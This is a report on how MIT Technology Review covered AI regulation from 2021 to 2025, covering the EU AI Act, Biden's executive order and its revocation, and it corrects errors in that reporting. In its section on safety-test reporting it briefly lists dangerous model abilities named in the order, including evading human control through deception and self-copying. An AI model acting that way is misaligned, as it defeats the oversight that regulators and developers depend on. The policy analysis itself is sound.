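# MIT Technology Review's reporting on AI policy, 2021 to 2025

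## The reporters, their newsletters and the kinds of policy they covered

MIT Technology Review is a magazine about new technology, owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Between 2021 and 2025 its reporters followed governments' first broad attempts to regulate artificial intelligence and explained them to a general audience. Most of that coverage dealt with three kinds of policy: a binding law, the European Union's AI Act; an executive order on AI, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023; and AI safety institutes, government bodies that Britain, the United States and several other countries set up to test advanced AI models and study their risks.

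Melissa Heikkilä, Tate Ryan-Mosley and James O'Donnell did most of the reporting. Only Heikkilä arrived as a specialist in AI policy.

### The reporters

Heikkilä joined the magazine in May 2022 and left for the Financial Times in January 2025, according to Talking Biz News' *Financial Times hires Heikkilä as AI correspondent*. Before joining, she worked at The Economist, the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat and then Politico Europe. At Politico, she covered AI policy from London and Brussels, according to her biography for the Slush conference, *Melissa Heikkilä*.

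Heikkilä says she was the first reporter to obtain an early draft of the AI Act, in 2021. *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (Heikkilä, 2021) ran under her byline in Politico on 14 April 2021, about thirteen months before she changed jobs. It described a draft that Politico had obtained a week before the European Commission, the EU's executive, was due to publish its proposal. The technology news site Verdict credited Politico with breaking the story, as did *Leaked Commission's plan on artificial intelligence* (kolaja.eu, 2021), a post on the website of Marcel Kolaja, then a Czech member of the European Parliament. These two credits are good evidence that Politico published first.

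The draft would have banned some uses of AI and kept others off the European market unless they met the EU's standards. Companies that broke the rules would have faced fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of turnover. Heikkilä listed software already in use that would count as "high risk": programs that scan CVs, judge creditworthiness, hand out social security benefits, process asylum claims or help judges decide cases.

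The leak let critics respond to the plan a week before the Commission released it. In that time Kolaja published a list of four gaps in the plan, and other members of the parliament were already asking for a complete ban on facial recognition in public spaces. But the law firm Allen & Overy, in *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021), noted that the official text of 21 April differed substantially from the leaked version.

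The magazine was already covering AI policy by then, without Heikkilä. IAPP's *Recent moves may signal notable change in AI enforcement*, a news summary from an association of privacy professionals, describes an article MIT Technology Review ran after the European Commission published its proposal. The article discussed the European plan alongside a warning from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that selling racially biased algorithms could already be illegal under US law. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the magazine that the warning looked like part of "a sea change".

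The staff of that period included Karen Hao, the senior AI reporter, who covered the ethics and social impact of AI, and Eileen Guo, who covered technology policy. Hao left at the end of March 2022 (Roush, 2022, *MIT Tech Review's Hao is leaving*). Heikkilä arrived within weeks and began her coverage in May, publishing her first guide to the European law on the 13th. The magazine had already been covering AI policy for at least a year.

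Ryan-Mosley held other jobs at the magazine before covering policy. MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, *Tate Ryan-Mosley*, describes Ryan-Mosley as a former technology consultant who worked as a researcher on special newsroom projects and then became a data and audio reporter, focusing on the social and political impact of new technologies. The magazine's *Our mission* page, with a staff list from early in the period, already lists Ryan-Mosley as a data and audio reporter. The policy newsletter began in late 2022.

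O'Donnell was on the staff by February 2024, after a reporting fellowship at the American documentary programme FRONTLINE, and had become senior reporter for AI by 2026. The beat is a different one from Heikkilä's. On a personal portfolio page, O'Donnell, in *Senior reporter at MIT Technology Review*, names AI companies as a subject, along with the ways AI meets "policing, war, and surveillance". The portfolio includes six stories for the magazine:

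- the Pentagon's plans to have companies train models on classified data
- a prison telephone company's use of AI to monitor inmates' calls
- a police technology that can track people where the law bans facial recognition
- AI-generated video at the Department of Homeland Security
- AI's energy use
- AI music generators

None of the stories in O'Donnell's portfolio explains a new regulation. They are plainly more about how governments use AI than how they regulate it, but reporters pick their own best work for a portfolio, so this proves little about the rest of O'Donnell's output. When Heikkilä left for the Financial Times, the magazine lost the reporter who had followed the AI Act since before its publication. The two publications later started a joint newsletter, *The State of AI*, which Talking Biz News also reported.

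### The newsletters and the usual forms

Much of this reporting reached readers by email. The Algorithm, on AI, went out on Mondays under Heikkilä's name, and The Technocrat, on technology policy, went out on Fridays under Ryan-Mosley's. They were two of five weekly newsletters, each with one named reporter, that together had almost 400,000 subscribers by 2023. These figures come from the Online Journalism Awards' *MIT Technology Review* (2023), an award entry written in the magazine's own voice, so its praise of the newsletters is not independent.

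The same entry dates all five to late 2022, which is right for the set, but Hao had already been writing The Algorithm for years. The Webby Awards recognized it in 2019, and in 2020 the magazine's *Newsletter Preferences* page listed it for Fridays with the description "Artificial intelligence, demystified". Heikkilä took over an established newsletter whose readers expected it to explain AI.

The magazine's signature format for policy was the numbered explainer. A typical example, *Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act* (Heikkilä, 2023), opens with the news that negotiators had reached a deal after nearly 40 hours of final talks. A couple of paragraphs then explain what the law covers and what it leaves alone. The numbered takeaways follow, each headed by a claim that a busy reader can understand without reading further. The first is that the AI Act brings in binding rules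 on transparency and ethics.

The form is good for explaining a law's practical effect quickly and showing readers which parts do not concern them. Heikkilä, for example, wrote that most uses of AI, including spam filters, would "get a free pass". But the form also compresses a great deal. The legal scholars Kaminski and Selbst (2026) needed a full law-journal article, *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, to explain the law, because it depends on European institutions and background rules that American readers do not know.

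The bigger problem was speed, because Heikkilä was explaining a law whose final wording the public could not yet read. Negotiators reached their deal on Friday 8 December 2023, and her newsletter went out on Monday 11 December. Nearly four weeks later, *The EU AI Act*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, still warned that the details of how the law would work would stay unclear until the EU published the compromise text. Any comparison of the newsletter with the official text has to allow for this timing.

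Explainers also tend to repeat stock phrases. Heikkilä (2022) opened *A quick guide to the most important AI law* in May 2022 by calling AI a "Wild West", and the phrase returned in the December 2023 newsletter. It makes the case for a new law vivid but overstates how lawless AI was. The magazine had reported in April 2021 that American consumer law might already apply to biased algorithms.

The magazine also repeatedly published forecasts and interviews. The forecasts appeared around the turn of the year and set out what reporters expected lawmakers to do over the next twelve months. They are the easiest pieces to judge afterwards because readers can compare the predictions with what happened. The interviews were with officials responsible for a policy. They can reveal why a government chose one approach over another, which seldom appears in the official text, though the officials have an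 obvious interest in making the policy look good.

### What gives each kind of policy its force

A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it. Kaminski and Selbst trace the AI Act's design to Europe's product safety rules. The act sorts AI systems into tiers by risk and attaches duties to each tier, much as the EU does for machinery or toys. The law firm Pillsbury notes in *EU AI Act* that new supervisory bodies and substantial penalties back these duties, which apply to companies that import, distribute or use a system as well as to its developer. A change of government in one country cannot cancel the act, because undoing a European law takes another European law. When the EU decided in 2026 to postpone part of the act, it had to pass a new law to do so.

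Popular Science's *EU's powerful AI Act is here. But is it too late?* reported in December 2023 that officials could not enforce any of the new rules until 2025 at the earliest. That was more than three and a half years after the Commission's proposal, in a field where products change within months.

An executive order is much quicker than passing a law because the president signs it without a vote in the legislature, but it mainly instructs the government's own staff. JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses, described Biden's order as a set of principles and tasks for federal agencies, such as doing research, writing regulations and publishing reference material. An order can impose duties on private companies only where Congress has already given the president that power. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which presidents normally use in national emergencies, to make developers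 share certain safety test results with the government.

The magazine warned in its October 2023 explainer, *Three things to know about the White House's executive order on AI*, that a future president could overturn the order at any time. President Donald Trump did so on 20 January 2025. The requirement to share test results ended immediately, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported.

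A testing body has the least formal power. An AI safety institute can examine a model, publish its findings and recommend good practice. In most cases it cannot demand access to a model or block its release, so its work depends on companies agreeing to take part. According to Bloomberg Government, the US institute, part of the Commerce Department, was meant to write voluntary guidelines and best practices. Companies that cooperate get free expert testing and may hope to head off stricter rules, but these are reasons to take part only while the burden is small.

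An institution with weak powers can still last. Biden's order prompted the creation of the US institute, which outlasted the order. The government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and kept it running. So readers of the magazine's 2023 coverage could not necessarily tell from whether a policy was binding how long it would last.

### How ChatGPT changed the subject

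The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for, and that use determined which rules applied. Heikkilä listed high-risk systems in Politico, and every item on the list is a task, such as scanning CVs or deciding on benefits.

A foundation model does not fit that scheme. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021 for a model that developers train on very broad data and that they or others can adapt to many different jobs. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind. Because the same model might write a poem or rank job applicants, it has no obvious place in a law built around uses until someone applies it to a particular use.

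It can be unclear who should be responsible when one company builds a product on another's AI model. Suppose a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a large company's model. The tool is clearly high-risk, so the duties fall on the small firm. But the small firm did not choose the training data and cannot inspect it, and if the model is biased, only the large company can fix the cause. Lawmakers could leave all the duties with the firm that builds the tool, or give some to the model's developer, however the model is later used.

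The problem existed before most politicians noticed it. Then, in November 2022, nineteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, OpenAI released ChatGPT and made a language model available to anyone with a web browser. The Week's *The EU's landmark AI Act 'rushed' out as countdown begins on compliance* says the release "upended" progress on the law. *EU reaches agreement on landmark AI regulation* (2023), from the law firm Baker McKenzie, likewise describes the draft as evolving rapidly to keep up with the technology.

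"Upended" is a little strong. The risk tiers survived into the final law, and Kaminski and Selbst still treat them as its core. Lawmakers added a second set of rules for what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models. Before the final text, reporters mostly used "foundation model" for roughly the same thing.

ChatGPT also made readers more familiar with AI policy. In May 2022, Heikkilä's guide to the AI Act was headlined as being about the most important AI law "you've never heard of". By December 2023, she could begin an article with "It's done. It's over." and expect readers to know she meant the AI Act.

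### Timeline, April 2021 to December 2025

| Date | Policy event | At MIT Technology Review |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Politico publishes the leaked draft on the 14th; the Commission proposes the AI Act on the 21st | A piece on the future of AI enforcement in Europe and the United States |
| May 2022 | The European Parliament and the member states work on their versions of the law | Heikkilä joins; *A quick guide to the most important AI law*, 13 May |
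| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The set of five newsletters starts in late 2022, with The Algorithm and The Technocrat |
| October and November 2023 | Biden signs his order on 30 October; Britain opens its AI safety summit on 1 November | *Three things to know about the White House's executive order on AI*, October |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act on the 8th; it enters into force on 1 August 2024 | *Five things you need to know about the EU's new AI Act*, 11 December |
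| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on the 20th | Heikkilä leaves and starts at the Financial Times on the 27th |
| November and December 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the rules for high-risk systems; Trump signs an order against state AI laws | *The State of AI*, the joint newsletter with the Financial Times |

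## How the magazine explained the EU AI Act

Heikkilä and Ryan-Mosley explained the AI Act mainly in four articles published between May 2022 and March 2024. Lawmakers were rewriting the law for most of that time, so the articles describe different versions of it. Lawmakers changed the list of banned uses considerably and added the rules for general-purpose AI models late in the process.

### How the law changed from one article to the next

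In *A quick guide to the most important AI law* (May 2022), Heikkilä presented the act as a law about uses of AI. She wrote that it would require extra checks for high-risk uses and could set a global standard if it succeeded. Her guide described the Commission's proposal fairly.

Ryan-Mosley's *Five big takeaways from Europe's AI Act* (2023) followed the European Parliament's vote on its own version of the Act on 14 June 2023. The Parliament wanted to ban emotion recognition in schools, workplaces and policing, and all live facial recognition in public places. It also wanted to treat the recommendation algorithms of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, and it added duties for foundation models and generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound).

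Ryan-Mosley got one of those duties wrong, reporting that the draft would ban copyrighted material from the training data of large language models. The draft would instead have required developers to publish a detailed summary of the copyrighted material they used, as Bjarnason points out in *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models*. A ban would have kept almost every large language model off the European market, because developers train them on books, news articles and web pages that are mostly under copyright.

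The Parliament's version was its negotiating position, and parts of it were dropped in talks with the member states. In December 2023 Heikkilä listed recommender systems among the uses that the law would not regulate. Police could still use emotion recognition. The negotiators also did not keep the full ban on live facial recognition that the Parliament had supported in June, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

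The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, but the final Act gave them their own chapter. Heikkilä joked that the law had taken so long that people were still talking about the metaverse when the Commission proposed it. She wrote that after ChatGPT, lawmakers felt they had to take foundation models into account.

Her explanation is right about the Parliament but leaves out the member states. Their governments had been drafting rules for general-purpose AI since late 2021, and the common position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, already included some. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, therefore calls the story that ChatGPT surprised the negotiators incomplete. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* is harsher, arguing that lawmakers "bolted" the new chapter onto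 a nearly finished law because they wanted to pass something before their terms ended in 2024. Both accounts accept that the original proposal did not properly provide for these models, but they disagree about how well lawmakers fixed the problem.

The final talks nearly failed over foundation models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. *Why the EU AI Act was so hard to agree on* (2023), which introduced Ryan-Mosley's article on the sticking points, reported that the negotiators then missed their first deadline, on Wednesday 6 December. They eventually agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models, with heavier ones for the most powerful. Heikkilä also interviewed Dragoș Tudorache, the Romanian legislator who led the negotiations for the Parliament with Brando Benifei of Italy. Tudorache had entered the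 talks with the Parliament's ban on live facial recognition, but the final law lets police use it in some cases.

### What the act requires

**Banned uses.** At the top of the scale are uses that the EU considers too dangerous to allow. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its guide to the law, now lists nine:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
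- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

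Several of these bans have exceptions. For example, the ban on predicting crime covers predictions based only on a person's profile or personality, and police may still use software to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts.

Companies may sell high-risk systems, the next tier down, if the systems meet strict requirements. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, or because it is a safety component of a product that the EU already regulates, such as a surgical robot. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

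In her March 2024 article *The AI Act is done*, Heikkilä confused high-risk uses of AI with banned ones, writing that high-risk uses in fields such as health care, education and policing "will be outlawed" by the end of the year. This was probably a slip, since three months earlier she had correctly described high-risk systems as legal but subject to strict rules. It was still serious, because a hospital manager who read only the March article could have concluded that diagnostic AI was about to become illegal.

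The December article contains a subtler error about who must assess the effects of a system on people's rights. Heikkilä wrote that all organisations offering essential services, such as insurance and banking, would have to do so. Under the final text, a bank must make the assessment only if it uses a high-risk system to judge creditworthiness, and an insurer only if it uses one to assess risk or set prices for life or health insurance. The duty also falls on public bodies, and on private companies that provide public services, when they use most kinds of listed high-risk system. The article therefore left out one of the rule's main targets, local authorities that use AI to decide on benefits.

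**Labelling.** The third set of duties is about telling people when AI is involved. Heikkilä wrote that tech companies would have to notify people dealing with a chatbot or an emotion recognition system, label deepfakes, and design their systems so that others could detect AI-generated media. She rightly called this a step beyond the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. The final text, however, gives only some of these duties to developers. They must ensure that chatbots identify themselves and that generated images, sound and text carry a machine-readable mark. The organisation using the system must label deepfakes and tell people when emotion recognition is running, so a shop or a political party can break the labelling rules without having developed any AI.

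All developers of general-purpose AI models have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. These duties partly help a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on a large company's model, because the large company now has to explain what the model can and cannot do.

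Developers of the most powerful models also have to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In December 2023 Heikkilä warned that companies would judge for themselves whether the stricter rules applied to them. That was a reasonable worry, since only the developer knows exactly how much computing power it used. Under the final text, a developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and the Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative. In its guidance, the Commission notes that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks too, for instance because very many people use them.

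In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite requests from experts and governments. The rule, which negotiators designed for a handful of models, may therefore soon cover many ordinary ones.

In March 2024 Heikkilä told readers that free, open-source models would escape many of the AI Act's obligations if their developers shared every detail of how they built them, including architecture and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). This is roughly right, but developers can keep the training data private and still qualify, and the exemption is narrower than this suggests. It removes the duties to keep technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model, but developers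 still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover the most powerful models, so a company such as Meta could release one openly and still face the full set of duties.

Heikkilä reported that the act would let people complain about AI systems and get explanations of decisions that affected them. Anyone can complain to a national authority, but the right to an explanation covers only decisions that rely on a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly serious effects. The act does not include a right to compensation.

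Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) gives the maximum fine for using or selling a banned system as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for giving the authorities false information. The December article put the lowest tier at 1.5 percent, the figure in the political deal, which lawmakers reduced in the final wording.

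### An example: emotion recognition in a school and in a clinic

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have allowed a camera system that watches pupils' faces and tells the teacher who is bored or anxious. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) welcomes the Act's ban on such systems as an addition to the Commission's proposal.

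Today the company may not sell the system for this purpose, and the school may not use it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply: someone sells the system, puts it into service or uses it; the system infers emotions; this happens in a workplace or an educational institution; and the purpose is neither medical nor related to safety. The classroom camera meets all four. The parents' permission would make no difference, because the ban has no exception for consent. One reason for the ban, set out in *Recital 44* of the act, is that such systems can lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups.

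The ban does not apply if a clinic uses the same software to help a therapist follow a patient's moods, because the patient is neither an employee nor a pupil there. If a school used the software as part of a pupil's medical treatment, the medical exception would cover it. The exception would not cover a school monitoring all its pupils for signs of stress, because the Commission interprets it narrowly in its February 2025 guidelines and excludes general monitoring of wellbeing.

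The clinic's software is legal but still high-risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) explains that the same technology is either prohibited or high-risk depending on the context. The developer will have to meet all the high-risk requirements once they apply, and the clinic has to tell patients that the system is running. In her March 2024 article, Heikkilä correctly reported both the ban and the medical exception, but she did not mention that a permitted system has to meet strict requirements, so readers could easily have mistaken the exception for a complete exemption.

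### The objections and the replies to them

On the day of Heikkilä's December newsletter, Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act* that both tech lobbyists and digital rights groups disliked the deal on the act.

Heikkilä presented the rights groups' case through Access Now, which condemned the act for not banning facial recognition outright. Member states answered that police need the technology for the worst crimes. The final text allows live identification in public only to find victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat such as a terrorist attack, or to locate suspects in specific serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand.

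This answers only part of the objection. Police can still run facial recognition on recorded footage, which the act treats as high-risk but does not ban. The act also exempts national security entirely. Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Computer Weekly that this exemption was "a get-out-of-jail-free card" for countries and companies. Caterina Rodelli of Access Now added that police and migration authorities could keep using the most dangerous systems.

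Some evidence supports their view. Tech Policy Press' *One Year On, EU AI Act Collides with New Political Reality* points to Austria, where the authorities used facial recognition to track climate activists, and to Hungary, which legalised its use at Pride marches. These cases show that European governments will use the technology on peaceful protesters, but the courts must decide whether the act allows it.

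Heikkilä reported industry's main objection, that the rules would kill innovation, as part of the fight over foundation models. Supporters of the act replied that most AI faces no new duties. Lawmakers also relaxed some requirements. The 2021 proposal required training data to be free of errors, which nobody could guarantee for such large data sets, but the final text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

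Later events have partly supported industry's complaint. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the burden of compliance had turned out "heavier than expected". It attributes this more to late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments than to the requirements themselves. Industry's broader claim, that the act would drive innovation out of Europe, is much harder to test while most of the high-risk rules have yet to apply.

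### The dates, expected and actual

Heikkilä wrote in March 2024 that the act would enter into force in May and that the bans would follow by the end of the year. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the bans applied from 2 February 2025. She was right about the six-month interval between the two, but the member states did not give their final approval until 21 May and the EU did not publish the law until 12 July, which delayed every later date.

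The larger delay came from the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied with the act, but the two European bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what the law required in practice. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That was six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

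| Step | What Heikkilä expected | Date in the 2024 law | Date now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | May 2024 | 1 August 2024 | Unchanged |
| Bans | By the end of 2024 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged; the ban on AI-generated sexual images applies from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | One year after entry into force | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged; the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026 |
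| Labelling | Two years after entry into force | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for most duties; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of systems already on sale |
| High-risk systems by use, such as hiring | Two years after entry into force | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Three years after entry into force | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause. As the table shows, the Omnibus gave a company selling recruitment software sixteen more months to comply but gave a chatbot developer almost no relief.

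The extra time may not help. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". This slightly overstates the case, because the Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as one, which should take some systems out of the high-risk category for good. But Raposo is largely right about companies that sell recruitment software, which face much the same requirements at a later date. They also still lack most of the standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable that its research service keeps up to date.

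## How it covered Biden's executive order and its reversal

Biden signed his order on AI on 30 October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. By the next day, Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä had published an explainer, *Three things to know about the White House's executive order on AI*. They wrote that developers would have to share some safety test results with the government and that new standards would cover the labelling of AI-generated content. They also warned that the order included little on enforcement and that a later president could overturn it. These warnings proved more accurate than their account of what companies had to report.

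### The duty to report safety tests

According to the article, developers would have to share a new model's test results if they showed a possible risk to national security. The official text in the Federal Register (2023) applies this duty to a class of models it calls "dual-use foundation models", regardless of the test results. These have at least tens of billions of weights and are very good at something dangerous, or could easily become so. The order gives three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model belongs to the class even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from accessing these abilities.

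A company developing such a model had to report its test results whatever they showed. Under the article's version, a company that saw nothing alarming in its results could have kept them private, and officials could not have checked its judgment.

Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä probably worked from the White House's fact sheet, which The Markup's *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) reprints with comments. The fact sheet applies the duty to models that pose a serious risk to national security, which could easily be misread as applying it to tests that show a risk. In a newsletter a few days later, Ryan-Mosley presented a sentence from the fact sheet, about federal agencies labelling their messages, as a quotation from the order.

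The order's definition was hard to apply to planned training, which the government also wanted reported, because nobody knows for certain what a model can do before it exists. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical criteria, the order therefore relied on the amount of computing used in training. The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 simple calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), mostly multiplications and additions. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen.

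The threshold applies to the total number of calculations in a training run, however long the run takes. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* gave it as 10^26 operations per second, which is a speed. The order does contain a speed, 10^20 operations per second, but it applies to computing clusters, whose owners had to report their location and capacity. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training takes longer because chips spend some of their time waiting for data.

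A developer can estimate the amount of computing before training begins, so it knows early whether the rule will apply. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the order required the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly. The AI Act's threshold for its strictest duties is a tenth of the order's.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about:

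- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected the training from attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done to make the model safer

The red-team tests were supposed to follow guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, had not yet written. In the meantime, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that copy themselves. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to report, and the reporting rules did not let the government stop a release.

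The Download, the magazine's daily newsletter, promoted the explainer by saying that the order would require AI companies to be more transparent about how their models work. That overstated the requirement, because the reports it required went to the government, not the public, and dealt more with security and testing than with how a model works.

The article was right that the order lacked detail on enforcement. The section on reporting names no penalty for a company that fails to report. The order's legal basis was also open to challenge. Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä called the use of the Defense Production Act "surprising", and the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, later argued that Biden had stretched the act beyond its text and history. Biden used the act to collect information, whereas earlier presidents had used it to increase production, build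 up stockpiles or give government orders for physical goods priority. The objection is reasonable, but Trump revoked the order before it could matter much.

### Labels for AI-generated content

The Download called labelling the most notable of the new standards. The order began a long series of reports and guidance, though readers could easily have concluded that AI-generated images would soon carry labels. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on existing tools, then 180 days to write guidance on them. The White House budget office then had another 180 days to tell federal agencies how to label their own content. If each office had used all its time, the last step would have come in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

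Ryan-Mosley wrote in a November newsletter that the order did not require companies or government agencies to use the technology. TRAILS, an AI research institute, reprinted the newsletter as *The Inside Scoop on Watermarking and Content Authentication*. Ryan-Mosley's claim is clearly right about companies, but agencies would at least have received instructions.

The newsletter also explains the technology better than the original article did. A watermark is usually an invisible mark that a detector can find in a piece of content. Content authentication instead keeps a visible record of where a picture or recording came from and who edited it. The White House planned to work with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the group behind one such system. Its system lets a camera, an editing program and a social media platform each add an entry to a picture's cryptographically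 protected history. Both methods depend on people choosing to use them.

Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Ryan-Mosley that watermarks provide "basically zero information" because detectors so often miss real marks or find false ones. He gave the example of a fake message carrying a hidden White House watermark, which might fool more people than a message with no mark. Feizi had not studied content authentication, so his criticism does not extend to C2PA's system.

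NAB Amplify, a broadcasting industry website, quotes a broader objection from Renée DiResta and Dave Willner alongside the magazine's article. They supported watermarking but thought the order relied too much on it. They argued that much of the harm comes from open-source models, including sexual images of children and of people who never consented, and that someone who makes such images will not add a watermark. This is a stronger argument than Feizi's because better watermarks would not solve the problem. Ryan-Mosley and Heikkilä had warned in the article about a different problem, that detection tools were easy to fool.

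### The promises that came before the order

The article said that the order built on "voluntary requirements" from August 2023, but AI companies had made these voluntary commitments in July. The first seven to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, they promised among other things to research safety, to pay outsiders who found flaws, and to red-team models before release. Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete".

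The order made part of this binding. Developers of powerful models had to hand over the results of any tests they ran, though companies could still decide whether to test a model, at least until NIST wrote its guidance.

Heikkilä returned to the promises in July 2024 with *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago*. She asked the companies what they had done about each commitment and asked outside experts about their answers. She found better red-teaming and more work on watermarks, but no meaningful transparency or accountability. The findings were unflattering even though the method favoured the companies by letting them choose what to tell her. Transformer, an AI policy publication, checked the commitments separately at the same time and called the companies' record "patchy".

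A company that broke a promise risked little more than bad publicity, so Heikkilä's review helped enforce the promises in a small way. Few other people were asking each company to account for its actions.

### The forecasts of January 2024

The magazine began 2024 with two sets of predictions. *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?*, which the Boston Global Forum republished, predicted that policies would turn into "concrete action" that year. It described the American approach as friendly to industry, emphasizing best practices and leaving each agency to write rules for its own part of the economy. That description fit Biden's order, and the explainer had similarly called the White House's approach "friendly to Silicon Valley" the previous October.

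The forecast that agencies would carry out many parts of the order was also broadly right. By the time of KSL's report, for example, companies already had to tell the government about models above the threshold. But the article greatly overstated the role of the small, new US AI Safety Institute by saying it would execute most of the order's policies. The order divided its tasks among much of the government. The Treasury had to report on cybersecurity at banks, the Defense Department had to commission a study of biological risks, and the Energy Department had to build tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear weapons.

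The magazine was rightly cautious about Congress. In October the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford told the reporters that Congress was "deeply polarized and even dysfunctional" and unlikely to pass a meaningful AI law soon. The January article listed bills on transparency, deepfakes and platforms without predicting that any would pass. More than two years after Bradford's remark, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that no national law explicitly regulated AI.

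The article also predicted, less accurately, that the United States would grade uses of AI by risk, in a framework similar to the AI Act. It cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Chris Meserole, the head of an industry lobbying body, said every agency and sector would now have to put into practice. The comparison with the AI Act was misleading from the start, because NIST's framework is voluntary advice on how an organisation can find and manage risks. It does not ban anything or sort uses of AI into legal tiers.

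Biden's order did contain a plan to give the framework more force in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to work the framework into safety guidelines for that infrastructure. Agencies then had 240 days to take steps towards making suitable parts of the guidelines compulsory. Even if every agency met its deadline, the second period ended in late December 2024, four weeks before Trump took office. Independent regulators were not required to take part. Meserole's "have to" therefore overstated the framework's force even under Biden.

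The other forecast, *Four lessons from 2023* (MIT Technology Review, 2024), focused on elections. It said that generative AI would affect the 2024 elections, "likely in a dramatic and unprecedented way", but that the details were hard to predict. *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* also predicted that the presidential election would shape the debate through misinformation and social media.

The election affected AI policy mainly through its result, though deepfakes circulated during the campaign. *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* discussed the order and the coming election within a few paragraphs of each other but did not repeat October's warning that a new president could overturn the order. This was the most serious omission in the magazine's forecasts, because readers planning for 2025 needed to know that the order might not survive. The order's fate was still uncertain after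 the vote, though. The Mercatus Center noted that Trump had vowed to repeal it but could not say whether he would cancel all of it or make repeal a priority.

### How Trump reversed the policy

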